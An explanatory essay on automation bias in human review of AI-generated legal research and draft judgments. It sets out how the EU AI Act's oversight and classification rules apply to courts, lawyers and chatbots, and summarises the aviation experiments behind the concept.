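# Automation bias and human review of AI legal output under the EU AI Act

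## What automation bias is, and what reviewing a legal draft involves

Automation bias is the tendency to accept or over-rely on an automated system's output instead of checking other available information. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots in flight simulators. The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, mentions it in Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These systems face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban, and they include some that help judges research the law or draft judgments. Human oversight means that people can understand, monitor, override and stop a system in use. One form of it is human review, in which a person checks a particular output before anyone relies on it. In legal work, this review usually ends with a signature.

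In March 2026, New York's court system adopted a model rule that individual judges may apply to AI-assisted filings. Under the rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they carefully reviewed it and made sure it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that certification makes the lawyer personally responsible for the text but does not establish whether the review worked. That depends on the detection rate, the share of errors in an output that a reviewer finds. If a draft contains eight errors and the reviewer finds 75% of them, two remain in the signed filing.

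### Two kinds of error, and their opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. One is the commission error, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation from an automated system although available information contradicts it. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots on simulated flights received a false engine-fire message from the cockpit's alerting system. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators would help confirm a fire, but almost all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

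A lawyer makes the legal equivalent of this error by repeating a tool's misstatement of what a judgment held without opening the judgment. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a US federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose writer admitted taking propositions from an AI tool in Westlaw, a large legal database, without confirming them.

An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students performed a simplified flying task. Some had an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, although the gauges were in plain view.

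For a lawyer, the aid that gives no warning might be an AI citation checker. The lawyer runs a brief through it, sees no warning beside a citation, and doesn't open the case. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) injected errors into 1,300 excerpts from briefs and tested AI models as checkers. GPT-5, taking about 15 steps per excerpt, caught 84.4% of the errors. Newer models may do better, but a lawyer who relied on that checker to flag every error would have missed roughly one injected error in six.

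Complacency is a related term that writers often use loosely. In the narrow sense, it means monitoring an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. It describes how a person monitors the system, whereas omission and commission errors describe the person's mistakes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

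Reviewers can also under-rely on a machine by rejecting correct output. Researchers study a version of this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. A reviewer who strikes out a sound citation just because an AI wrote it has under-relied. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against automation bias can push reviewers into under-reliance, harming the people whose cases they handle. Reviewers therefore need what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A reviewer who accepts everything from a very accurate system will usually be right, even without this ability.

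### When accepting a wrong answer is not bias

An invented case in a signed brief proves that the review failed but gives little evidence of why. The reviewer may have checked the point and misjudged it. She may have lacked the knowledge to spot the error, as a tax lawyer might with an immigration judgment. Or she may have reasonably relied on a tool that is usually right.

The last possibility needs some care, because no one can check everything. Roughly, a check is worth making when the probability that a claim is wrong, multiplied by the harm of letting it through, outweighs the time and effort needed to establish whether it is correct. Otherwise, leaving the claim unchecked is a sensible use of time, even if it later turns out to be false.

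Among Skitka's students, those with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it, so relying on the aid helped overall. The aided students' mistakes still look like bias because the gauges, a better source, were on the same screen. The researchers had told the students that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, so a glance at the gauges would have shown whether the aid was right. The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet many followed it even when the gauges contradicted it.

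Reading a judgment takes far longer than glancing at a gauge, so a failure to check that was indefensible in the simulator can be defensible in legal work. A lawyer could justify leaving a minor point unverified in an exploratory memo, but not in a filed brief. Judging when a check can be skipped requires knowing the tool's error rate on the task at hand, and Williams finds no adequate evidence of that rate.

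Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, think the word "over-reliance" is misleading. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and found that some readers made more errors on some cases when they used it. This could happen even when readers distrusted the software. One explanation they propose is that dismissing false prompts may leave less time and attention for searching the rest of the image. Similarly, a lawyer who spends the afternoon clearing false warnings from a citation checker could run short of time to review the argument, even without trusting the checker.

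A collection of bad filings is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision will rarely show automation bias, since establishing a psychological bias usually requires many data points. A study needs three things that ordinary legal practice does not provide.

The first is a comparison group without the aid. Skitka's unaided students faced the same six events and missed an average of 0.18, or about 3%, while aided students missed 41%. Without that group, the aided students' misses might have reflected only a dull task. Aided students also made 3.92 out of a possible six commission errors, but these have no unaided baseline, because a person can only follow a wrong recommendation if one is given. For legal drafts, a reasonable substitute would be to plant the same false statement in a memo that reviewers believe a junior colleague wrote.

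The second requirement is that researchers plant, or "seed", the errors in the machine output. Because they then know how many errors the text contains, they can calculate a detection rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Seeding works well for matters with a definite answer, such as whether a case exists or a quotation is accurate, but less well for the outcome of a case. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that nothing outside legal procedure can establish that a judicial decision is correct, so an experimenter who seeds a "wrong" outcome may simply be disagreeing with the reviewer.

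Third, the study needs a record of what each reviewer checked. If the log shows that a lawyer opened the judgment, spent ten minutes on it and still accepted a false summary, the error probably came from misjudgment or missing knowledge. If she never opened it, automation bias is a better explanation, provided the check was worth the time.

Many studies of AI advice use a different design, which does not transfer easily to drafts. A participant answers a question, sees the machine's advice, and answers again. Researchers then measure how often participants switch to the advice or how far they move towards it (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance strictly, as switching from a correct first answer to incorrect advice. The design cannot measure reliance when the first answer already matches the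 advice. A lawyer reviewing a draft typically has no first answer, because she sees the question and the machine's answer together.

### How a legal AI tool produces research or a draft

These tools run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use those patterns to generate new text. A model on its own has no built-in step for consulting a law report, so it can hallucinate, or invent or misstate content, for example by citing a case that does not exist.

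To reduce this, legal products commonly search for sources before writing, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *LexRAG* (2025), a benchmark for legal consultation systems, divides the method into three steps. A search component first fetches relevant passages from an external collection, which in law might hold statutes and judgments. The software then adds those passages to the user's question, and the language model writes a response from the combined text. The response may be a research answer with citations or, if the user also supplies the facts and documents of a case, a draft brief or judgment.

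Retrieval reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them, according to earlier legal research cited in *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025). The search can return the wrong passages or miss the important one, and the model can misstate a passage it was given. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight research-built systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. On questions about the EU's data protection regulation, 20.1% of GPT-5's answers with one search method, and 36.2% with the other, contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

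The better of those two systems gave answers containing about 18 separate claims on average, and only 1.5% of claims were faulty. Four answers in five had no faulty claims. Half of the rest contained exactly one, so a reviewer would be looking for a single sentence in a long and mostly accurate text. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and its successors may well make fewer errors, but the remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to spot.

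Models tend to fill gaps in the retrieved material. Demir gave models passages from US court opinions that cited a case, and asked which of several holdings the court had cited it for. In 1,670 items he had swapped the correct holding for a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items, and in one item all six chose the planted substitute. They were mostly cheaper models running with little or no reasoning, so the strongest systems may do this less often.

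### What a full review would consist of

Williams distinguishes errors that are present in a draft, which a reviewer can check against the legal record, from material that the draft leaves out. A review that covered both would involve four steps:

1. Open every source that the draft cites, in a legal database and not just in the tool's own summary. This exposes invented cases. It should also show whether a later court has overruled the decision or a legislature has amended the statute.
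2. Read the relevant passage in context and compare any quotation with the original.
3. Test the proposition. The source may be real and the quotation exact, and the draft may still claim more than the court decided. Here the reviewer needs legal judgment as well as access to the text.
4. Look for missing authority, and for material facts in the case file that the draft ignores.

The fourth step differs from the others because nothing in the draft points to what is missing. Williams gives the example of AI-generated filings that omit controlling decisions of New York's appellate courts, which one judge there described as a major problem. Every citation in such a filing could be genuine and accurate. Links to sources speed up the first two steps, but they do not help the reviewer find a case that the tool never retrieved. Williams argues that the only way to find it is to redo the work that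 the tool was supposed to do.

That makes a full review almost as much work as doing the research unaided, and a lawyer may reasonably ask what she gained from the tool. Williams sets out her choices. She can decline the task, do without the tool, or confine it to parts of the work where she knows its limits and can check the result. She can also verify everything, however much work that takes, or verify what is practical, accept some risk on the rest and certify the filing. The last two choices end in the same certification, so a judge cannot tell from the signature which one she made.

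## What the AI Act requires of human overseers, and which legal work it covers

The AI Act's human oversight rules cover AI systems that courts use to research the law or draft judgments. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it, and the court must assign that oversight to someone competent. These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. On the European Commission's current reading, the rules do not cover a lawyer who uses similar software to write a brief for a court. The lawyer's duty to check the draft comes from professional conduct rules and from the court itself.

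### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in professional work. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that both definitions cover public bodies as well as companies. A court that buys a drafting assistant is therefore a deployer, and a court that builds one for its own judges is both a provider and a deployer.

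Article 14 mostly sets duties for the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the article's five paragraphs as they stood on 27 July 2026.

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. This could be a demanding standard, but Article 14 sets no measure of effectiveness, such as a minimum error-detection rate for overseers.

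Paragraph 2 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. In a court, the right most obviously at stake is the right to a fair trial. Under the same paragraph, oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, so legislators meant it to supplement those requirements.

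Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In a drafting assistant, a built-in measure might be a link from each legal proposition to the passage that supports it. A measure for the deployer might be an instruction that the judge open every cited judgment before signing.

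Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
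- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it.

Some of these abilities are easy for a judge to exercise. She can stop a drafting assistant by closing it, and she already has the power to reject its draft. Finding the errors is much harder, and none of the five abilities quite describes it. Point (a), which mentions detecting anomalies, comes closest. An invented case would probably count as an anomaly, but an accurate citation attached to a slightly overstated holding fits the word less well.

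The Act names automation bias in point (b). It singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which fairly describes a tool that drafts judgments. However, the provider only has to enable the judge to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can display a warning on the screen, but it cannot control the judge's weekly caseload.

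Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to pick a person out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

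This is the only part of Article 14 that requires anyone to check a particular output before acting on it. The other paragraphs require that people be able to oversee the system. In the previous section's terms, Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system but human review only of biometric matches. It has no equivalent rule for draft judgments. A two-person rule would take far more work there, because a judgment may contain dozens of claims to check instead of one.

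### What the court has to do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties (European Commission, *Article 26*). Paragraph 2 requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A judge already has the authority and legal competence but may lack training in how a particular tool fails. "Support" could reasonably include enough time and access to a legal database, although Article 26 does not say so.

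A duty to review individual drafts could arise indirectly, through the instructions for use. Article 26(1) obliges the court to take appropriate measures to ensure that its staff follow them, so the court's duty depends heavily on the provider's wording. If the instructions require judges to open every cited source, the court must take steps to see that they do, but it has little to enforce if the instructions only advise judges to use the output with care. Article 26(3) leaves the court free to organise its own staff and resources.

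The remaining duties concern the system as a whole. The court must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, as the Act defines that term. It must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. It must keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. As a public authority, it may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Article 26(11) requires it to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, so a litigant should learn that the court used one.

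Under *Recital 61* in the Act's preamble, AI tools can support a judge's decision-making power but should not replace it, and final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties. Recital 61 also doesn't specify how much independent work the human decision requires. A judge who reads a generated draft, finds it persuasive and signs it has formally made the decision, even if she opened none of the sources.

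### Which legal work counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers AI systems intended to help a judicial authority determine the facts and the law and apply that law to a particular case, whether the authority or someone acting on its behalf uses them. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which settles disputes outside court.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the fullest guide to this wording. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have been published by early December, so details may still change. The guidelines are not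 binding, but Secure Privacy expects the authorities enforcing the Act to use them as a starting point. A provider that departs from them would need to document its reasons.

Under the draft's interpretation, a judicial authority is mainly a court or tribunal. The term excludes the bodies that manage and fund the courts. It also excludes regulators such as data protection authorities, even though their decisions affect people's rights. Public prosecutors generally belong under the Act's separate law enforcement category, but some may also count as judicial authorities if national law makes them sufficiently independent.

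Court-appointed experts can fall within point 8(a), because they may act on the court's behalf when they prepare a report on its instructions and under its responsibility. Experts appointed by a party do not fall within it, even if they use AI to analyse the same evidence for the same trial.

By the same reasoning, paragraph 416 of the draft excludes systems intended for parties and their legal representatives, including tools that help attorneys submit documents to a court. The European Commission excludes them because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. It does not argue that lawyers' tools are more accurate or that lawyers check them better. As a result, a false citation can reach a judge in a party's brief without anyone having used a high-risk system.

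Arbitration is generally covered. Point 8(a) extends to dispute resolution bodies when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, and arbitral awards usually bind them much as a judgment would. Consumer schemes whose decisions bind only the trader are also covered, since the outcome need only bind one side. Mediation is usually not covered because it tends to end in a voluntary agreement, but this depends on national law. For consumer disputes, 2025 amendments to another EU law also require that parties be told if a dispute body uses automated means in its decision-making, and allow them to ask for a human review of the outcome.

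### Where search ends and interpretation begins

Under the draft, point 8(a) does not cover tools used in court that only organise documents, fetch statutes or run keyword searches, because they give a judge access to legal sources without interpreting them. A system is likely to be high-risk once it interprets those sources, resolves an ambiguity or draws a legal conclusion, and suggesting precedents based on the facts of a case is enough to meet that test.

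In a retrieval-augmented generation system, the search component alone would usually fall outside point 8(a). Adding a language model that reads the retrieved cases and explains how they apply to the dispute would bring the whole system within it. On this reading, the two limbs of point 8(a) are alternatives, so a tool that only interprets the law is covered even if it never applies the law to the facts or recommends an outcome.

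The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page sets out worked examples from the draft, and the table below gives a selection.

| Tool used in a court | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes decisions in small claims from case data and templates | High-risk | It is close to the decision and affects it |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case | High-risk | The selection influences the decision |
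| Clusters similar claims, finds past decisions and suggests text for the judgment | High-risk | The combined output may influence the outcome |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence and points to documents | Outside point 8(a) | It organises material without evaluating it |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8(a) | The work is technical, although selecting the key arguments could change this |
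| Sorts incoming claims by type of case | Exempt | The task is narrow or preparatory |
| Improves the style of a judgment that a judge has written | Exempt | It refines finished human work |
| Compares a judge's draft with the file and lists facts it may have missed | Exempt | It checks finished human work |

Automation bias makes some of these distinctions hard to defend. Building a chronology can require choices, for example when two witnesses give different dates for a meeting. A judge working from the chronology may also never notice that the tool left out an event.

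The draft also seems inconsistent about summaries. It classifies identifying the relevant legal aspects of a text and summarising it as interpretation, but it exempts a national case-law database that summarises decisions and search results, as narrow procedural tasks. The two positions may be compatible if the test is whether the tool works from the facts of a live case. But a judge who repeats a summary's misstatement of a holding makes the same commission error whichever tool produced the summary.

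### The exemptions, and why adding a reviewer is not one of them

The exempt tools in the table benefit from Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter. It removes a system from the high-risk category, although the system's purpose is on the Annex III list, if the provider intends it for one of four things:

- a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- improving the result of a human activity that someone has already completed;
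- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless there is proper human review;
- a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing files.

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions, but the European Commission wants all four read narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, but they must document that assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. The filter is never available to a system that profiles people, as CCBE (2025), the body that represents Europe's bars and law societies, pointed out in a consultation response. A tool that sorts incoming claims would therefore lose its exemption if it also scored claimants for reliability.

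Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft, a provider cannot exempt a system from the rules simply by requiring human involvement, such as having a judge check everything. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. The reviewer's role can still help to show, for instance, that the machine's task is only preparatory. The Commission applies this to the tool that sorts claims. If the tool also recommends whether a case is admissible, it loses the exemption, even if court staff later review the recommendation.

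This seems right. Otherwise a promise of human review would release providers from the very rules that are supposed to make human review effective.

Human review is part of the exemption for detecting patterns. For example, a system might flag a decision that departs from similar past ones, and an official might then reconsider it. The Commission interprets "proper" review as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer has to consider the elements behind the original assessment together with the system's result, and the system should explain the discrepancy as well as flag it. The Commission's description of review is more demanding than anything in Article 14.

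The tool in the last row of the table, which lists facts that a judge's draft may have missed, is exempt because it improves finished work. It could be very useful, since omissions are the hardest errors to find, but it could also cause omission errors. A judge who gets an empty list may stop looking, even though the tool may have missed something. Because of the exemption, the tool's provider has no duty under Article 14 to make her aware of that risk.

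### Three cases

#### A judge's drafting assistant

If a court buys a system that reads the case file, finds the applicable law and drafts the reasoning and decision, the system clearly falls within point 8(a), and no exemption applies. The vendor cannot avoid this by dividing the product into separate modules for search, fact extraction and writing, because connected components are assessed together under the draft guidelines, as are AI agents that pass work to one another.

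The vendor must design the system so that overseers have the five abilities listed in Article 14(4). The court must choose competent overseers, register its use of the system and inform the parties. In practice, the judge who signs the decision would probably also be the overseer. The AI Act sets no procedure for checking drafts, so how closely she must check one depends on the vendor's instructions and on national rules about how judges reach and explain decisions.

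#### A law firm's research tool

A law firm might license almost identical software to prepare its briefs. If the provider intends it for lawyers, it falls outside point 8(a), and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. But the Act defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so if the provider also advertised the product to judges, it would probably be high-risk. The provider could avoid this by selling courts a separate version.

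The firm is still a deployer of an AI system, so the Act's duty on AI literacy applies to it. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stated reason was the burden on businesses, particularly small ones. A firm that offers its lawyers a reasonable course on hallucinations would probably comply, even if they don't check their citations afterwards.

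Professional conduct rules require more of the individual lawyer. The CCBE's Code of Conduct for European Lawyers, which covers cross-border work, requires lawyers to represent clients conscientiously and diligently and to decline matters they are not competent to handle. It also forbids them from knowingly giving a court false or misleading information. The duty of diligence is likely to matter more than this ban, because a lawyer who cites an invented case without looking it up does not know that it is fake. National bars also enforce their own rules through discipline.

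Guidance on AI mostly applies these existing duties to new tools. The CCBE's October 2025 guide to generative AI discusses duties such as confidentiality, competence and independence. Courts can add their own rules for filings, like the New York certification in the previous section. A lawyer's obligations therefore vary with her bar and the court she files in, but they have the advantage over Article 14 of attaching to the particular document she signs.

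#### A general chatbot that a judge uses unofficially

An everyday chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, even if a judge pastes the parties' submissions into it and asks for a draft judgment. The task is the same as the drafting assistant's, and the risk to the parties is at least as great, but classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies. The European Commission states that the circumstances in which a judicial authority uses a system are not decisive. If the provider never offered the chatbot for judicial work, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply.

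The first of two possible ways around this result is Article 25, under which anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. One judge who habitually drafts judgments with a chatbot probably doesn't change its intended purpose, because that purpose is whatever the provider specified. A court that configures a chatbot to draft judgments and gives it to all its judges comes much closer to changing it. If Article 25 applies, Regulation 2026/1744 requires the original provider to share technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which chatbot companies are likely to do in their terms.

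The other possibility comes from the draft's treatment of elections, which are also in point 8 of Annex III. For elections, the Commission leaves general-purpose systems outside the high-risk category if they have sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that declines to offer voting advice. An authority might argue by analogy that a chatbot should decline to write judgments, but the Commission's examples for courts do not include such a case.

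In the meantime, the limits on the judge probably come from her court's own policy, judicial ethics and the law on confidentiality and personal data. It is also unclear whether the court or the judge is the deployer, because a judge who uses a chatbot the court never authorised may be using it under her own authority. The Act therefore attaches the fewest duties to the least supervised way of using AI in a court.

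### Does the Act assume that review works?

Article 14 gives human overseers many tasks, but for high-risk systems, the Act's text does not support the view that legislators took effective review for granted. If they had, they would have had no reason to name automation bias, to require training and support for overseers, or to impose separate duties to reduce errors before a person sees the output.

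Of those duties, the ones in Articles 9 and 15 matter most here. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. These declarations could supply some of the evidence on error rates that Williams finds missing for legal tools, provided that the provider measures accuracy on the work judges do. A judge could not use an average over easy questions to decide which parts of a draft she can safely leave unchecked.

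In effect, the Act requires providers to make effective review possible and relies on deployers to find capable people to do it. Whether those people catch the errors is an empirical question, and proving compliance raises separate problems.

The criticism applies more strongly to Article 50(4), a transparency rule that also covers systems that are not high-risk. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that an AI generated it. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the publication. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT.

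The labelling rule in Article 50(4) rarely covers briefs, because lawyers write them for a court and not to inform the public. It might cover a law firm's online article about a new statute, or a court's press release. If a press officer uses AI to turn a judgment into a plain-language summary, the tool counts as administrative under the Commission's draft and falls outside point 8(a). The summary also needs no label once someone has reviewed it and the court has taken editorial responsibility. Article 50(4) itself sets no standard for that review, so a summary can go unlabelled after a careful comparison with the judgment or after a quick read that misses a misstated holding, and the public cannot tell which review it received.

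### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Parliament voted on the regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, and entered into force on 27 July.

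The main high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those in point 8(a), and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The literacy duty has applied since February 2025, but the amendment later weakened it.

If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market or into service before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same type and model share this grace period. For systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A court that starts using a drafting assistant in November 2027 could therefore have almost three more years before Article 14 applies to the assistant. Private arbitration institutions have no such deadline, so a system they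 use could stay outside the rules indefinitely if its design doesn't change significantly.

Few of these products are likely to stay unchanged for long, because vendors regularly replace their language models. A new model that writes the drafts differently could well count as a significant change in design.

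## Cockpit and control-room research: theory and experiments

Most of the early experiments on automation bias took place in flight simulators, and some of the theory behind them came from industrial control rooms. The first section described students and pilots who followed a faulty aid although accurate instruments contradicted it. Researchers disagree about whether people in this situation stop consulting the other instruments or consult them but give them too little weight. The answer matters because the AI Act emphasizes overseers' awareness of automation bias. Awareness might prompt someone to look, but it may do little for a person who has looked and misjudged what she saw.

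### Why people might miss a machine's errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators whatever they could not automate. This usually includes watching for failures and taking over when one occurs, and Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both jobs. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over demands more skill than usual, because the plant is already behaving abnormally, but an operator who rarely controls it by hand is out of practice.

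Bainbridge's argument also covers checking a computer's decisions. If the computer weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its working in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. On this account, people become less effective as backup when automation improves, and Bainbridge concluded that the systems that fail least may need the most investment in operator training.

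Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who ran several of the experiments below, proposed that people use an aid as a mental shortcut, or heuristic. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues described automated cues as a replacement for "vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, and the magazine's article adds social reasons: people tend to make less effort in a group, and they may treat the computer as a teammate that shares the work or defer to it as an authority. If this is right, errors should be most common among people who regard the aid as responsible for the task, and could occur even when nobody is particularly busy.

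Parasuraman and Manzey argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that attention is central to both problems. Each time the automation works, a busy person learns that she can safely look at something else. She checks it less often, and the habit strengthens as long as nothing goes wrong, until she misses a failure. She may also look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows. The theory predicts that people will monitor automation well when it is their only task and badly when other tasks compete for their attention.

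Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. But a person may judge a system's average performance correctly without knowing which functions are weak or when it is likely to fail. Lee and See therefore also ask how closely a person's trust reflects differences between the system's parts and from one moment to another. They recommend showing users how the automation has performed and how it works. They accept that trust is only a guide to reliance, because workload and other pressures also affect how much people rely on automation.

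The dispute continues. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a "cognitive heuristic" account from an "overtrust" account. The theories are compatible in many situations, and more than one could be true of the same person. They differ most clearly over someone who distrusts an aid and follows it anyway, which is roughly what Skitka's students did.

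### Students with a mostly reliable aid

The experiment that produced the 41% omission rate in the first section involved 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Each student had to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target using a joystick, and also press buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The eight trials lasted just over eight minutes each and included 100 events in total.

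The aid gave correct directions for 88 events, no direction for six, and a wrong direction for another six, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. The students made an average of 3.92 commission errors, following about 65% of the wrong directions. Skitka reports that only one student made none, while 23.1% made all six, so the errors were not confined to a few careless participants.

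Her figures also let readers separate the aid's benefits from its harms. The table gives the average numbers of correct responses, some calculated from her error counts and totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without aid | Correct with aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct direction | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 | +11.18 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 | −2.26 |
| Gave a wrong direction | 6 | about 6 | 2.08 | −3.92 |
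| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 | +4.99 |

Students without the aid scored about six out of six in the third row because they had no false direction to follow. Skitka counted any response to a silent event as a success, even pressing the wrong button. This probably explains why unaided students seem to do better on silent events than on ordinary ones.

The aid prevented about 11 errors per student and caused about six. If the rates in the table stayed the same, it would prevent more errors than it caused until it failed on roughly one event in five. The rates would probably change, though, since people might check a less reliable aid more often. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. At the failure rate in the experiment, the aid's advantage disappears if an error it causes is about 1.8 times as harmful as one it prevents.

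A simple theory of excessive trust does not easily explain the students' behaviour. As the first section described, they thought the aid was less reliable than it was. By Lee and See's standard they trusted it slightly too little, yet most of them followed most of its mistakes. Lee and See could reply that trust is only one influence on reliance, or that the students' trust was too coarse, because knowing that an aid is wrong about one time in 16 does not tell anyone which of its directions to doubt.

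Skitka's questionnaire results fit the shortcut theory better. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. In her table, students who thought the aid gave more wrong directions made fewer commission errors, although she describes the opposite relationship in the text. Neither correlation establishes a cause. Students who checked the gauges often would have noticed more wrong directions and followed fewer of them, whatever they originally believed about the aid.

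### Airline pilots and the false engine fire

Students in a simplified task might behave differently from professional pilots. The experiment with the false engine-fire message, which Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, tested professionals who flew "glass cockpits", in which screens have replaced most of the dials. They flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Almost all of them responded to the false message by shutting down an engine.

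*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) revisits what Mosier calls phantom memory. Pilots in a simulator justified shutting down an engine by citing several indicators they remembered seeing that confirmed a fire, but the simulator had never displayed them. Mosier suggests that experience can work against pilots here, because those who know what an engine fire normally looks like may see what they expect to see.

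This is hard to explain purely as a failure of trust or effort. A pilot might have skipped the other instruments and later filled the gap in her memory, which would fit the shortcut theory, or she might have looked at them and misread them, which would fit the attention theory. Without a record of where the pilots were looking, either explanation is possible. The finding also means that a person's own account of having checked is weak evidence that she did.

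The false-fire experiment had no comparison group without the alerting system. Another study, which Aviation Today describes briefly, comes closer to having one. Some crews used traditional paper checklists, and others had equipment that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. Of the crews with automatic sensing, 75% shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. Skitka's report describes what seems to be the same simulation, in which the computer indicated severe damage to one engine while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. The comparison suggests that the automated equipment changed the professionals' decisions.

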